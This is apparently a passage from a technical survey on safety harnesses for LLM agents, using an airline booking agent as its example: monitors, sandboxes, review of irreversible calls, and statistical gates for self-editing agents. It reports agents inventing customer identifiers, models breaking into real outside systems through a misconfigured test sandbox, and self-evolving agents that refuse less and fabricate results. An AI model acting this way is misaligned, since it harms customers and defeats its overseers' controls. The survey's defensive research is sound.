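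Ignoring earlier rounds is risky for the booking agent. If it cancels one reservation per round, it may still have to read back a cancellation from the first round.

### Updating software without stopping it

The same problem arises when developers replace the code of a program that has to stay online, such as a database. In 1996 Gupta, Jalote and Barua defined such an update as valid if the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached from its own starting point. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether an update is valid.

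Whether an update is valid is undecidable. Take any program $Q$, and let the new version run $Q$, erase $Q$'s data and then sit idle forever. Suppose the update puts the running program directly into the idle state. The program will stay there, and the new version could have reached that state on its own only if $Q$ finishes. Deciding whether the update is valid would therefore mean deciding whether $Q$ finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. Cautious checkers and restricted languages, which offer ways around Rice's theorem, work here too.

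The definition also has problems. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) applies it to a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from one computer. If a computer is already over the limit and keeps its connections open, the server never reaches a state the new version could have reached, so the update counts as invalid. An update that disconnects every user would count as valid, even though the reason for updating a server while it is running is to avoid disconnecting users.

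Hayden and colleagues think it's a mistake to look for one definition that suits every update. They have developers write down what a client should be able to rely on. For example, a client that stores a value in a database and looks it up after any number of other operations should get the same value back, even if an update took place in between. A tool merges the old program, the new one and the code that converts the data into a single program that can switch versions at any permitted point. Existing verifiers can then analyze the merged program. The analysis took about four times as long as checking one version, and it exposed both deliberate and accidental bugs in the conversion code. The airline could similarly merge an old plan with its replacement and give the result to a plan checker.

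An update is easier to reason about if it happens only when nothing is using the part being changed. Kramer and Magee introduced a condition for this, called quiescence, in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (1990). A component is quiescent if it isn't running and no task in progress will use it, and the system has to keep it that way until the update is complete. Developers still use related ideas. For example, *The Case for DBMS Live Patching* (2024) describes bringing a database's threads to rest in a safe order before changing its code.

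Waiting for quiescence can take a long time. *Tranquility* (Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues, 2007) argued that quiescence was stricter than necessary and proposed a weaker condition. *Change Is the Only Constant* (Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi, 2022) compares several such conditions on a workflow that books a hotel, a car and a flight, and cancels the earlier bookings if one fails. Suppose developers update the hotel component after it has made a booking, and the new version uses a different format for booking numbers. If the car booking then fails, the new version may not find the hotel booking, or may cancel someone else's.

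To prevent this, each trip can use a single version of each component throughout, a condition known as version consistency. The developers can replace the car component while a trip is still at the hotel stage, because that trip will use only the new version. Quiescence would forbid this, since the trip will need a car. Once the trip has booked its car, the update has to wait until the workflow can no longer cancel that booking. Alternatively, the system can run both versions and let each trip keep using the one it started with. Sokolowski and colleagues warn that the weaker condition, tranquility, is unsafe when components depend on each other's internal details, as steps in a workflow often do.

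Sokolowski and colleagues also let updates that don't change a component's behavior go ahead whenever the component is idle. In simulations of 106 workflows, this reduced the delays from updates by 47.8 percent on average compared with earlier methods. At least 60 percent of the updates in the eight code repositories they analyzed were of this kind. An agent's harness should define this category more narrowly, because they include changes to documentation, and an agent's behavior depends on its tools' descriptions.

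Temporal logic can express what should happen to unfinished work. Zhang and Cheng (2006), in *Using temporal logic to specify adaptive program semantics*, added an operator for switching from one specification to another:

$$\phi \xrightarrow{\Omega} \psi$$

The run satisfies the old specification $\phi$ until the switch and the new specification $\psi$ afterward, while $\Omega$ restricts when the switch can happen. The part before the switch has to satisfy $\phi$ by itself, so if $\phi$ requires a lookup after every write, the program can't switch while a lookup is outstanding. If $\psi$ has the same requirement, the whole run meets it.

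A busy program might never reach a point where it has no unfinished work. One solution is to restrict the program once someone requests the switch, for instance by allowing lookups but no new writes. Another is to start the new behavior while the old program finishes its remaining work.

A limit on the whole run, such as one refund per conversation, can still fail even though both parts satisfy it.

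### Replanning with obligations outstanding

An agent that replans after every observation may switch plans dozens of times in one task. Suppose a customer asks the booking agent to cancel reservation 123. The verified plan is to do the flown check, cancel the reservation, refund the money and look up the reservation again. After the cancellation, the customer writes that they would prefer a travel voucher, so the agent replaces the remaining steps with this plan:

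```
email(customer, voucher_form)
```

The read-back rule requires a lookup after every write. The new plan contains no writes, so a checker that starts from an empty trace accepts it. But the agent has already cancelled the reservation and discarded the part of the old plan that contained the lookup. If the airline's server accepted the cancellation but failed to save it, the agent won't detect the failure. The passenger will then still have a booking and may be charged for missing the flight.

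The checker has to include what has already happened. Let $\sigma$ be the trace so far, $\pi$ the new plan and $\varphi$ the rule. The condition is

$$\forall \tau \in \text{Traces}(\pi).\quad \sigma \cdot \tau \models \varphi$$

where $\sigma \cdot \tau$ is the old trace followed by a possible trace of the new plan. Checking only $\tau \models \varphi$ is the mistake in the example. Soteria, which starts each proof with empty logs, has the same gap when it replans during a conversation.

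The harness doesn't have to analyze the whole trace each time. For the read-back rule, it can keep a set of the reservations that still need a lookup:

```
owed = empty set
for each call in the trace so far:
    if the call writes to reservation r:
        add r to owed
    if the call is lookup(r):
        remove r from owed
```

Here `owed` contains 123, so the checker accepts a new plan only if every path looks up 123. The agent can repair its plan by adding `lookup(123)` before the email. The harness should compute `owed` from the trace, because the agent may have lost track of the cancellation when the harness condensed its conversation.

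Other rules require the checker to keep different records when the plan changes. If the agent has used 14 of its 20 allowed model calls, the new plan can use only 6. If the old plan produced a note from a customer's file, the note must still count as customer data. Under the flown-check rule, an agent that replans between the check and the cancellation can rely on the earlier check if it is recent enough, but a checker that started from an empty trace would reject the new plan.

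The workflow researchers' replay test would be a poor choice here because it checks whether the new plan could have produced the whole history, and an agent's new plan usually covers only the remaining work. The voucher plan would fail even with the lookup added, because it doesn't include the cancellation. Replay makes more sense when someone edits a saved workflow that many runs are using.

Passing obligations on to a new plan doesn't guarantee that the agent ever meets them. The agent could keep replanning just before the lookup. Every plan would include the lookup and pass verification, but the lookup would never happen. A deadline prevents this if it carries over too. If the agent has to look up a reservation within three tool calls after changing it, and replans after one of them, the new plan must include the lookup in its first two calls.

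The harness also has to track which calls are still running when the agent replans. Suppose a refund request has timed out and the trace doesn't show whether the airline paid. If the harness treats the refund as failed, the new plan may cause a second payment. The harness should wait for a response or look up the refund's status. If the outcome is still unknown, it should accept only a plan that is safe whether or not the refund was paid.

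### Finish, migrate, compensate or abort

When an agent proposes a new plan in the middle of a run, the harness can decide what to do as follows.

1. Pause new tool calls and wait for those in progress. Record any whose outcome is unknown, and work out from the trace what the agent still owes.
2. Finish the old plan if it still works, the rules still allow it and waiting costs little. This suits an edit that only makes the plan faster. It doesn't suit an edit that responds to a failed step, a new law or a security problem.
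3. Otherwise, check the new plan against the trace so far. If it passes, migrate. If it fails because something is outstanding, send the agent the list and let it add the missing steps.
4. If an earlier step stands in the way of every acceptable plan, compensate for that step and check again.
5. If none of this works, abort and pass the case to a person.

In the shipment case with no matching state, the simplest option is to finish the old workflow by sending the goods and recording the shipment. If the company can't do that, perhaps because a new law requires the goods to go out before the bill, it can withdraw the bill. This returns the case to where it was after the shipment was prepared, so it can continue under the new workflow. Reichert and colleagues give the same two options for cases that fail the replay test: finish under the old version, or roll back to a point where the case can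 switch to the new one.

Compensation adds new actions without erasing the old ones. The customer has still seen the first bill and may already have paid it. If the agent cancels a hotel room to compensate for booking it, the cancellation is also a write, so the agent has to read it back too. It should use a version of the tool that can process the original booking number. Some violations can't be repaired. If the agent has cancelled a reservation without a flown check, rebooking the passenger may limit the damage, but the run still violates the rule.

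Aborting can leave a customer with a hotel and no flight. Before stopping, the harness should do any outstanding lookups it can do safely. The person who takes over then needs the trace and lists of the calls with unknown outcomes and what the agent still had to do.

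## Monitoring and sandboxing the running agent

Some guarantees hold whatever plan the agent writes. The interpreter that blocks cancellations without a check for flown flights enforces one rule this way. More generally, a harness can use a monitor and a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach regardless of what the program does. The airline needs both because a monitor covers only the actions that pass through it, and without a sandbox, a helper tool could bypass it.

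### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has information only about the run so far, not about what the program will do next or what it would have done with other inputs.

In Schneider's framework, a policy $P$ is a test on the set $\Pi$ of all the runs a program can produce. A halting monitor can enforce $P$ only if the test comes down to judging each run $\sigma$ separately:

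$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi.\ \hat{P}(\sigma)$$

Also, every bad run must contain a definite step after which nothing the program does can correct the violation. Otherwise the monitor would have to allow a violation that the program could correct later, and the program might stop before doing so. Together, these conditions limit a halting monitor to enforcing safety properties, such as the flown-check rule.

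In Schneider's main example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor is a small automaton that starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. From there it has no transition for sending, so it stops a program that tries. The definition of "send" has to include every way the program can send a message. Schneider's rule is the crude version of the booking agent's privacy rule. If the airline runs one automaton per rule and allows a step only when all of them accept it, the agent complies with every rule.

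Monitors that can only stop the program still can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the database" is one, because time keeps passing after the program stops. A limit of ten program steps would be enforceable. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues account for this difference by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The airline can enforce a rule that no cancellation comes more than an hour after its flown check, because the monitor can block a late cancellation. But blocking actions can't ensure that every refund arrives within seven days.

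### Why one trace can't show a leak

Information flow policies don't meet the first of Schneider's conditions. An example is the agent that reads about a customer's unpaid debt before it answers an outside travel agency. If the agent may accept or decline a booking whether or not there is a debt, there are four possible runs, and the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the customer has a debt.

Adding a monitor that stops the agent from accepting bookings for customers with debts leaves three possible runs. It also causes a leak, because the travel agency can now infer from an acceptance that the customer has no debt. Each of the three runs was also possible before, so a test that checks runs one at a time must accept the smaller set if it accepted the larger one. No such test can detect the leak.

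Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as a ban on sending after reading.

### Monitors that edit the agent's actions

A monitor can intervene without stopping the whole run. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also suppress individual actions, insert new ones, or do both. The last kind are edit automata. Every monitor's output must always obey the rule it enforces, and the monitor must not change the meaning of a run that already obeys that rule.

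In one example, a customer at a market may take $n$ apples only if they also pay for $n$ apples. A halting monitor has no good response when the customer takes the apples first, because the payment may or may not follow. An edit automaton holds back the take action. If the customer pays next, it releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and aborts the purchase. Ligatti and colleagues prove more generally that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs that can be tested on one run at a time. It withholds all actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them.

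This is of limited use for agents because an agent usually needs the result of one action to choose the next. If the monitor holds back a lookup, the agent can't continue. Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter standard for such interactive programs, which requires the monitor to pass on each action of a compliant run before considering the next. Under that standard, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties. The airline can hold back emails, since the agent rarely needs their results, but it has to decide about lookups immediately.

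Insertion is more promising. When the agent proposes `cancel(123)`, the monitor can run the flown check itself and suppress the cancellation if the answer isn't "none". It can also add `lookup(123)` after the cancellation, which enforces the read-back rule as long as an extra lookup does no harm. But a monitor can't insert what it doesn't have, such as a customer's consent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that edits the agent's call instead. After a denial, it searches for an edit that preserves the user's intent, then proves that the rules permit the edited call.

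### Software fault isolation

A monitor can check tool calls, but a helper tool's machine instructions could still overwrite the monitor's memory or call the operating system directly. Software fault isolation, a technique from 1993, puts the checks into the helper tool's own code, because stopping the processor before every instruction to consult a monitor would be very slow. Before the helper tool runs, other software inserts a few instructions, called a guard, before each operation that could reach outside the helper tool's own memory. For example, if the helper tool is about to write to an address it has just calculated, the guard first forces that address into the permitted range.

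The program could bypass the guard by jumping straight to the write. Native Client, Google's sandbox for running machine code in the Chrome browser, prevents this by dividing code into 32-byte bundles. No instruction may cross a bundle boundary, and each guard must be in the same bundle as the instruction it protects. A jump to a calculated address can land only at the start of a bundle, so it can't land between a guard and its instruction. A verifier checks jumps to fixed addresses before the program runs. The same rules stop a program from jumping into the middle of an instruction, where the processor would read the remaining bytes as a different instruction.

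The verifier checks the finished machine code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. But the code originally couldn't change after the check, which ruled out just-in-time compilers.

### Sandboxing code that changes itself

*Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code* (Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues, 2011) removed that restriction by running the just-in-time compiler inside the sandbox as untrusted code. The compiler can write new instructions to ordinary data memory, which the processor won't execute, but it can't write to executable memory. A trusted runtime has to install the instructions there.

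1. It checks that the destination is in executable memory and starts at a bundle boundary.
2. It copies the new code to its own private memory. Without this step, another thread could change the code between the check and the installation.
3. It runs the verifier on the private copy.
4. It confirms that the destination is unused and reserves it, as a single step that no other thread can interrupt.
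5. It copies the code into place. Until the rest is there, each bundle begins with a halt instruction, which ends the whole program if any thread reaches it.

The compiler can also request changes to installed code. The new code must pass the verifier, occupy exactly the same space, and keep every instruction boundary where it was. The guards must stay identical, and the change can't add any new guarded operations. A thread running the old code therefore can't land in the middle of a new instruction. The runtime replaces one instruction at a time, in a single write where the processor allows it. Otherwise it puts a halt instruction in the first byte, changes the remaining bytes, and writes the correct first byte last.

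Deleting code is harder, because a sleeping thread might wake up inside a region that now holds something else. The runtime first writes a halt instruction at the start of every bundle in the region, so no thread can enter. It then waits until every thread has called the runtime at least once, which proves that no thread is still in the region. The program can't reuse the memory until then.

The guarantee holds by induction over edits, since every permitted change preserves the constraints. The runtime checks the code only when it changes, and needs to examine only the changed bundles and the bundles they jump to.

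Ansel and colleagues adapted two language systems to the sandbox: V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and Mono, which runs C#. At most 2.63 percent of either system's code had to change. The table shows the average slowdown compared with the same systems outside the sandbox.

| System and benchmark | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| V8, its own benchmark suite | 28% | 51% |
| V8, SunSpider with each test run 100 times | 32% | 60% |
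| Mono, SciMark | 2% | 21% |

The 32-bit version was faster because the processor's hardware limited memory access, while the 64-bit version needed a guard for each calculated address. The cryptography tests slowed down the most, by 196 percent, largely because of a shortcut in how the 64-bit port of V8 stored large integers. These measurements come from a processor of around 2010, so the exact percentages won't apply to current machines. It is more informative to compare results within the same experiment. V8 rewrites its own code to remember where objects keep their properties, and turning this off made it about 12 times slower. Allowing self-modification and checking every change therefore slowed V8 much less than forbidding it.

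An agent's harness can follow the same order with helper tools. It should copy each helper to a place where the agent can't write, check the copy, and run only the copy. If it checks a file in the agent's own directory, the agent can edit the file after the check.

### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox can't establish whether a permitted action is right. If the booking agent has access to the refund tool, it can refund the wrong passenger without leaving the sandbox. L3M, Amazon's harness that uses capability tokens to restrict agents, has the same limitation. Eisenach and colleagues say its theorems cover what a tool call can do, but not whether the model should have made it.

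A sandbox also can't control data that has left it. An agent that can read a secret key can publish it in a file to a code repository it is allowed to use, and the harness can't take the key back. Eisenach and colleagues suggest dividing such work between two agents. For the airline, one agent could read customer files without network access, while another searches hotel websites without access to the files. The two would communicate only through messages that the harness carries.

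Let $F$ be the private files, $N$ everything the first agent sends the second, $W$ everything the second agent sends out, and $Z$ the public information. If the second agent can learn about the files only through $N$, and the harness pads $N$ to a fixed length of $k$ bytes, then

$$I(F; W \mid Z) \leq I(F; N \mid Z) \leq H(N \mid Z) \leq 8k$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ measures how much information a message can contain, both in bits. The first step holds because processing a message can't add information about the files, and the last step holds because a byte has eight bits. With $k = 20$, at most 160 bits can leak, no matter how many websites the second agent contacts.

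That is still enough to leak a 16-digit card number, which takes about 53 bits, so the bound protects a large database better than a single secret. The bound also fails if the agents can communicate in any other way, including through the timing of their messages. L3M provides the separate permissions but doesn't yet enforce a limit on $k$.

### Reviewing what can't be undone

A sandbox can't evaluate permitted actions, so someone may have to review them, but a person can't review everything an agent does. L3M selects calls for review based on whether the harness can undo the tool's effects and whether a token limited the tool's reach in advance.

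Each kind of access has one of four undo levels, from strongest to weakest: read-only, reversible, reversible only for the agent's own state, and irreversible. A tool that uses several kinds of access gets the weakest level among them. If the harness can undo the tool's effects, or if tokens limit every kind of access it uses, the tool is "tame" and the agent can use it without review.

| Action | Can the harness undo it? | Does a token limit its reach? | Reviewed by default? |
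|---|---|---|---|
| Change a file in the agent's own directories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish code to a named repository | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch a page from a listed website | No | Yes | No |
| Run a shell command without network access | No | No | Yes |

The harness computes a new tool's risk level from what the tool can access, so an agent can't avoid review by declaring the tool harmless. The harness also saves a file's old contents before each write so that the change can be undone.

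The rule about tokens would be too lenient for the airline. If a token limited the refund tool to the airline's own payment server, the tool would count as tame, even though it could still send a refund to the wrong person, and that money is hard to recover. Eisenach and colleagues say that the classification determines where review happens and doesn't mean that an action is harmless. The airline could use L3M's setting for reviewing every call, or require tokens to limit the size of refunds too.

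To start a review, a second language model reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, labels the call safe or "wild", and may suggest a tame alternative. The agent can then keep the call, switch to the alternative or withdraw. If it keeps a call labeled wild, it has to defend the choice, and the reviewer answers again. The harness asks a person only if they still disagree, which L3M calls a stalemate. If nobody is available, the harness refuses the call by default. It also treats a call as wild when the reviewer gives no clear verdict or can't be reached.

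Eisenach and colleagues measured the burden of review on their 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, reviewing only shell commands, which were about a quarter of all tool calls. Around 90 percent of the reviewed calls were eventually judged safe. The agent switched to a tame tool for about 6 percent and withdrew another 2 percent. Another 2.4 percent ended in stalemate, so a person would have had to answer about 24 questions for every 1,000 reviewed calls.

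Each review added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds. Eisenach and colleagues report that review increased model calls per attempt by roughly 85 percent and tokens by 50 percent. Successful attempts averaged 53.2 model calls without review, 100.9 (90 percent more) when the harness approved every stalemate, and 107.3 (102 percent more) when it refused them. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts was 41.7 percent without review, and 40.5 and 43.2 percent with it, but there were too few tasks to conclude much from those differences. The experiment did not measure how many harmful calls review prevents.

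### The verifier tax

Blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents still succeed when a verifier can reject their actions. The tests use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. It is a safe success only if the agent also broke no rules, such as the rule against changing an order before identifying the customer.

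The verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended in safe success. Checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. The original results don't show that enforcement reduces safe success, although a survey by Dantas and colleagues presents them as evidence that it does. The table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier had the rules in its instructions. Its figures are percentages of runs.

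| Model and setting | Success without → with verifier | Safe success without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 → 23.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 → 21.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 → 25.3 | 0.7 → 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 → 5.5 | 2.6 → 2.9 |

Safe success was close to zero without a verifier and never fell when Sah and colleagues added one, so the "tax" in this experiment was mostly computing time.

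The verifier was also weak. It was the same small language model as the agent, with different instructions, and if it rejected three proposals in a row, the harness carried out the last one anyway. That happened in only 28 runs, one of which succeeded, so the verifier must have accepted the rule-breaking action in nearly all the other unsafe successes.

Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent tried the name John Doe and the postal code 12345. The benchmark accepted them and opened an account. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low scores to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes, but nothing had blocked this agent. Ordinary code could catch many such cases by requiring every identifier in a tool call to appear in an earlier customer message or tool result. Sah and colleagues recommend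 a check of this kind, which a monitor can enforce because the rule is a safety property.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax as very low certainty because it comes from one unreplicated study. Later experiments with rules written in ordinary code are more encouraging. Soteria's monitor raised the success rate on airline tasks, and *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such checks can increase success because they stop the agent from corrupting the database in ways it can't repair.

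*NOMOS* (2026) reports a similar gain on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. The gain was clearest in repeated trials, where the chance of succeeding in all five trials, divided by the chance of succeeding in a single trial, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Tasks in which the monitor never blocked anything showed no loss. Results for the online shop were slightly negative, which *NOMOS* attributes to the order of the agent's actions. The shop allows only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can't update the address afterward, with or without a monitor.

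These benchmarks favor monitors because many violations leave the database in the wrong state, so the run would have failed anyway. Blocking is more likely to reduce success where breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish a job. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on Terminal-Bench under different system security policies. Seven tasks had no solution that complied with the strictest policy. On the other 82, success rates ranged from 65.1 to 72.5 percent across the policy conditions. Some apparent failures came from the benchmark's tests. In two tasks, agents built the required tool in a directory where they were allowed to write, but the test looked for it somewhere else.

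A block can also result from a fault in the harness. In the tests of *LEANGUARD*, the harness stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software connecting the guardrail to the benchmark. An agent can't fix such a refusal by following the rules more carefully, so the error message should indicate whether the call violated a rule or the check malfunctioned.

The airline can't measure any of this by replaying old traces through a new monitor. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so runs recorded without a monitor may not show how the agent will behave with one. The airline has to run the agent again with the monitor on, and count completed requests as well as blocked violations.

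### Testing the containment

Every guarantee a sandbox provides assumes that someone has configured it correctly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Proving the sandbox's code correct wouldn't have prevented this, because the code can work as designed and still have the wrong settings.

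The airline can test for this kind of error. Before each run, the harness can try to contact its own harmless outside server from inside the sandbox, and keep the agent from starting if the server responds. It should repeat the test during long runs, since someone may change the network. The test covers only the routes it tries. OpenAI goes further, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), by training its most advanced models without live internet access and having its strongest models continually test the containment.

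OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Schneider's theory assumes that a monitor can stop the program before its next step, but an outside order takes time to arrive. If the booking agent issues one refund per second, 35 more refunds could go out before it stops. So an emergency halt can't replace a monitor that checks each refund before it goes out, and the airline should test how long its own halt takes while the agent is busy.

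## Accepting and reversing lasting changes

A sandbox limits what an agent can do during a run, but any edits the agent saves carry over to later runs. Suppose the booking agent rewrites its saved plan for rebooking passengers. The airline can prove that edits of this kind preserve rules such as the flown-check rule, but not that the new plan will rebook more passengers, because that depends on a language model and on what customers ask for. Evidence that the new plan is better is statistical, so the airline has to decide how much to require. It also needs a way to remove edits that turn out to be mistakes.

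### Two gates for a new version

An edit usually responds to a failure, but it can fix that failure and still spoil tasks that used to succeed. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore propose a rule with two gates. The new version must gain enough on the tasks that the current version fails and change little on the tasks that the current version completes.

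Each task earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let $Z$ be the current version's failure rate, and let $L$ be the failed tasks' contribution to the change in average reward, which equals $Z$ times the average improvement on those tasks. Let $r$ be the average change on the successful tasks. Then

$$\text{gain} = L + (1 - Z)\,r$$

A task that fails in three runs out of ten counts 30 percent toward the failed group and 70 percent toward the successful one.

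The second gate limits the average size of the changes on successful tasks, counting gains and losses alike, to $\delta$. In the worst case every change is a loss, so $r \geq -\delta$ and

$$\text{gain} \geq L - (1 - Z)\,\delta$$

If the booking agent fails 40 percent of its tasks and the airline permits a change of 0.05, the possible loss is $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$. The first gate must then require $L > 0.03$, so the average reward on failed tasks must rise by more than $0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075$.

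### Allowing for sampling error

The airline can only estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. With hats for estimates, the full rule accepts an edit if $\hat{L} \geq \tau$, $\hat{D} \leq \delta$ and

$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0$$

Here $\hat{D}$ is the measured change on successful tasks, $\tau$ is the required contribution from failed tasks, and each $\varepsilon$ allows for error in one estimate. $\Delta$ is the gain that the rule guarantees with high probability.

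In one illustration, Cai and colleagues assume 2,000 task records, 1,000 additional failed tasks, and 20,000 runs of each version on every task tested. With a measured failure rate of 0.4, their formulas give $\varepsilon_Z \approx 0.035$, $\varepsilon_L \approx 0.092$ and $\varepsilon_D \approx 0.173$. The threshold then has to satisfy

$$\tau > 0.092 + (0.6 + 0.035)(0.05 + 0.173) \approx 0.234$$

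This is almost eight times the 0.03 needed without sampling error. The average reward on failed tasks would have to rise by more than 0.58. The test would take about 88 million runs, and the chance of accepting an edit that gains less than $\Delta$ could still be as high as 12 percent. No airline would use the rule with these numbers, which are so large because the formulas assume the worst case for every estimate at once.

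The second gate needs many runs because random variation looks like change. Suppose both versions succeed at a task half the time. If the airline runs each version once, the results will differ half the time, so the measured change averages 0.5 even though the true change is zero. The airline would need 200 runs of each version per task to guarantee that random variation adds no more than 0.05 to that average.

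Comparing average rewards directly is much cheaper. Wei and colleagues give a bound for a process that tests up to $K$ candidates in each of $T$ rounds, using $m$ fresh tasks per round and accepting a total error probability of $\beta$:

$$\text{gain} \geq \text{measured gain} - \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(KT/\beta)}{m}}$$

For a single candidate and $\beta = 0.05$, about 6,700 tasks are enough to confirm that a measured gain of 0.03 is a real improvement. However, this test does not limit changes on tasks that used to succeed.

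Strict tests also reject good edits. Cai and colleagues had a model generate 288 edits to a harness that solves data-science programming problems. They required a contribution of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and allowed a change of up to 0.50 on successful ones. Based on later runs on separate tasks, an estimated 26 to 39 percent of the edits met this target, depending on how the model had generated them, but the original validation on 48 tasks accepted only two. One rejected edit had a measured contribution of 0.146 with a lower bound of 0.038, and was confirmed to help in the later runs. The target was too loose to guarantee a gain in most settings. At a failure rate of 0.4, guaranteeing a gain while allowing a change of 0.50 requires a contribution above 0.30.

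### Errors over many edits

When an agent makes a series of accepted edits, the guaranteed gains add up, but so do the chances of error. Cai and colleagues prove that the total chance of error is at most the sum of the chances at each step, even if later edits depend on earlier ones. With a 12 percent chance at each step, this limit exceeds 100 percent after nine steps, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total at or below 5 percent over 50 attempts, the airline could allow 0.1 percent for each. Rejected attempts count too, because each was a chance to accept a bad edit.

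Permitted losses accumulate in the same way. If the airline allows each edit to lower the success rate on group bookings by one percentage point, 30 edits could lower it by 30 points without any one breaking the limit. The airline should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as its immediate predecessor.

The test data must be fresh each time. After the airline adopts a new version, its old records show which tasks the previous version failed, and the new version may fail different ones. The old test results also influenced which version the airline adopted. Suppose the agent, without trying to game the evaluation, proposes 20 useless edits that each have a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64 percent, and testing that edit again on the same tasks repeats much of the same luck.

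Wei and colleagues point out that keeping the test tasks secret or correcting for the number of comparisons doesn't solve this problem, because the test results still shape later edits. Some existing systems reuse their test tasks anyway. With five candidates in each of 50 rounds, Wei and colleagues' formula requires about 19,000 new tasks per round to confirm a gain of 0.03, or nearly a million in total. An airline that can't supply that many tasks should combine edits into fewer releases.

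### Why accepted improvements run out

The two-gate rule stops accepting edits before the agent is perfect. The contribution from failed tasks can't exceed the reward still missing, which is $1 - J$ if the current average is $J$. Since the rule requires a contribution above $(1 - Z)\delta$, no edit can pass once

$$J \geq 1 - (1 - Z)\,\delta$$

If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and $\delta$ is 0.05, this happens when the failure rate falls to about 4.8 percent, even with perfect measurements. With the sample sizes from the illustration above, it happens at about 22 percent.

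This ceiling exists because the rule assumes every edit does as much damage as the second gate allows. Cai and colleagues also offer a version of the rule that subtracts the losses measured for each edit, so an edit that harms nothing can pass above the old ceiling. The remaining gains still get smaller and harder to confirm. The theory proves that, in the worst case, the minimum number of test runs at least doubles each time the gap to a perfect score halves.

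### Better on average but less safe

A new version can pass both gates and still break a rare but essential requirement. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the new version could fail every task in a group that makes up 5 percent of the previously successful tasks and still pass the second gate. To protect such groups, the airline could limit the average change among the most affected 5 percent of tasks. Cai and colleagues show that this takes about 20 times as much data in the worst case, and smaller groups remain unprotected.

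The reward may also miss violations. If the agent earns full marks whenever a customer gets the requested cancellation, it loses no reward by skipping the flown check. Testing separately for violations helps but cannot rule out rare ones. If 3,000 test cancellations contain no violation, the airline can be 95 percent confident only that the true violation rate is below 0.1 percent, so the flown-check rule still needs a proof or a monitor.

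Researchers have measured declines in safety after agents learned from harmless work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved either its workflow or its memory by practising on ordinary programming problems. The researchers then asked it for malicious code. The table gives the percentage of requests it refused and the percentage it fulfilled.

| What the agent changed | Refused, before → after | Attack succeeded, before → after |
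|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 36.3 → 5.6 | 54.4 → 83.1 |
| Memory | 46.3 → 11.9 | 53.1 → 75.0 |

An acceptance rule based on programming scores would not have detected this decline. In another test, changes to memory made GPT-4.1 more likely to make up a result to satisfy a request, raising the rate from 60 to 70 percent.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) extended these tests to web browsing and household tasks. The agents practised on harmless tasks and then received harmful instructions. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, experience from harmless tasks can reduce safety in both settings.

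Comparing scores before and after learning doesn't show which edit caused a particular failure, or whether the failure happened by chance. *SEABench* (2026) criticizes the earlier misevolution work on these grounds and introduces a benchmark that traces failures to self-evolution over long sequences of tasks. The airline can investigate a single failure by repeating the request many times with and without the suspect edit.

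### Edits that come with a way back

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, require each lasting edit to come with a tested method for removing it. Before the edit, a capture program saves the information needed to reverse it. Afterward, a recovery program uses that information to restore the earlier state. If the edit creates something new, such as a network connection, the harness also records a receipt that identifies it. Writing $s$ for the original state, $m$ for the edit, $w$ for the capture program, $R_m$ for the receipt and $u$ for the recovery program, the recovered state is

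$$\hat{s} = u\bigl(m(s),\ w(s),\ R_m(s)\bigr)$$

and it has to match $s$.

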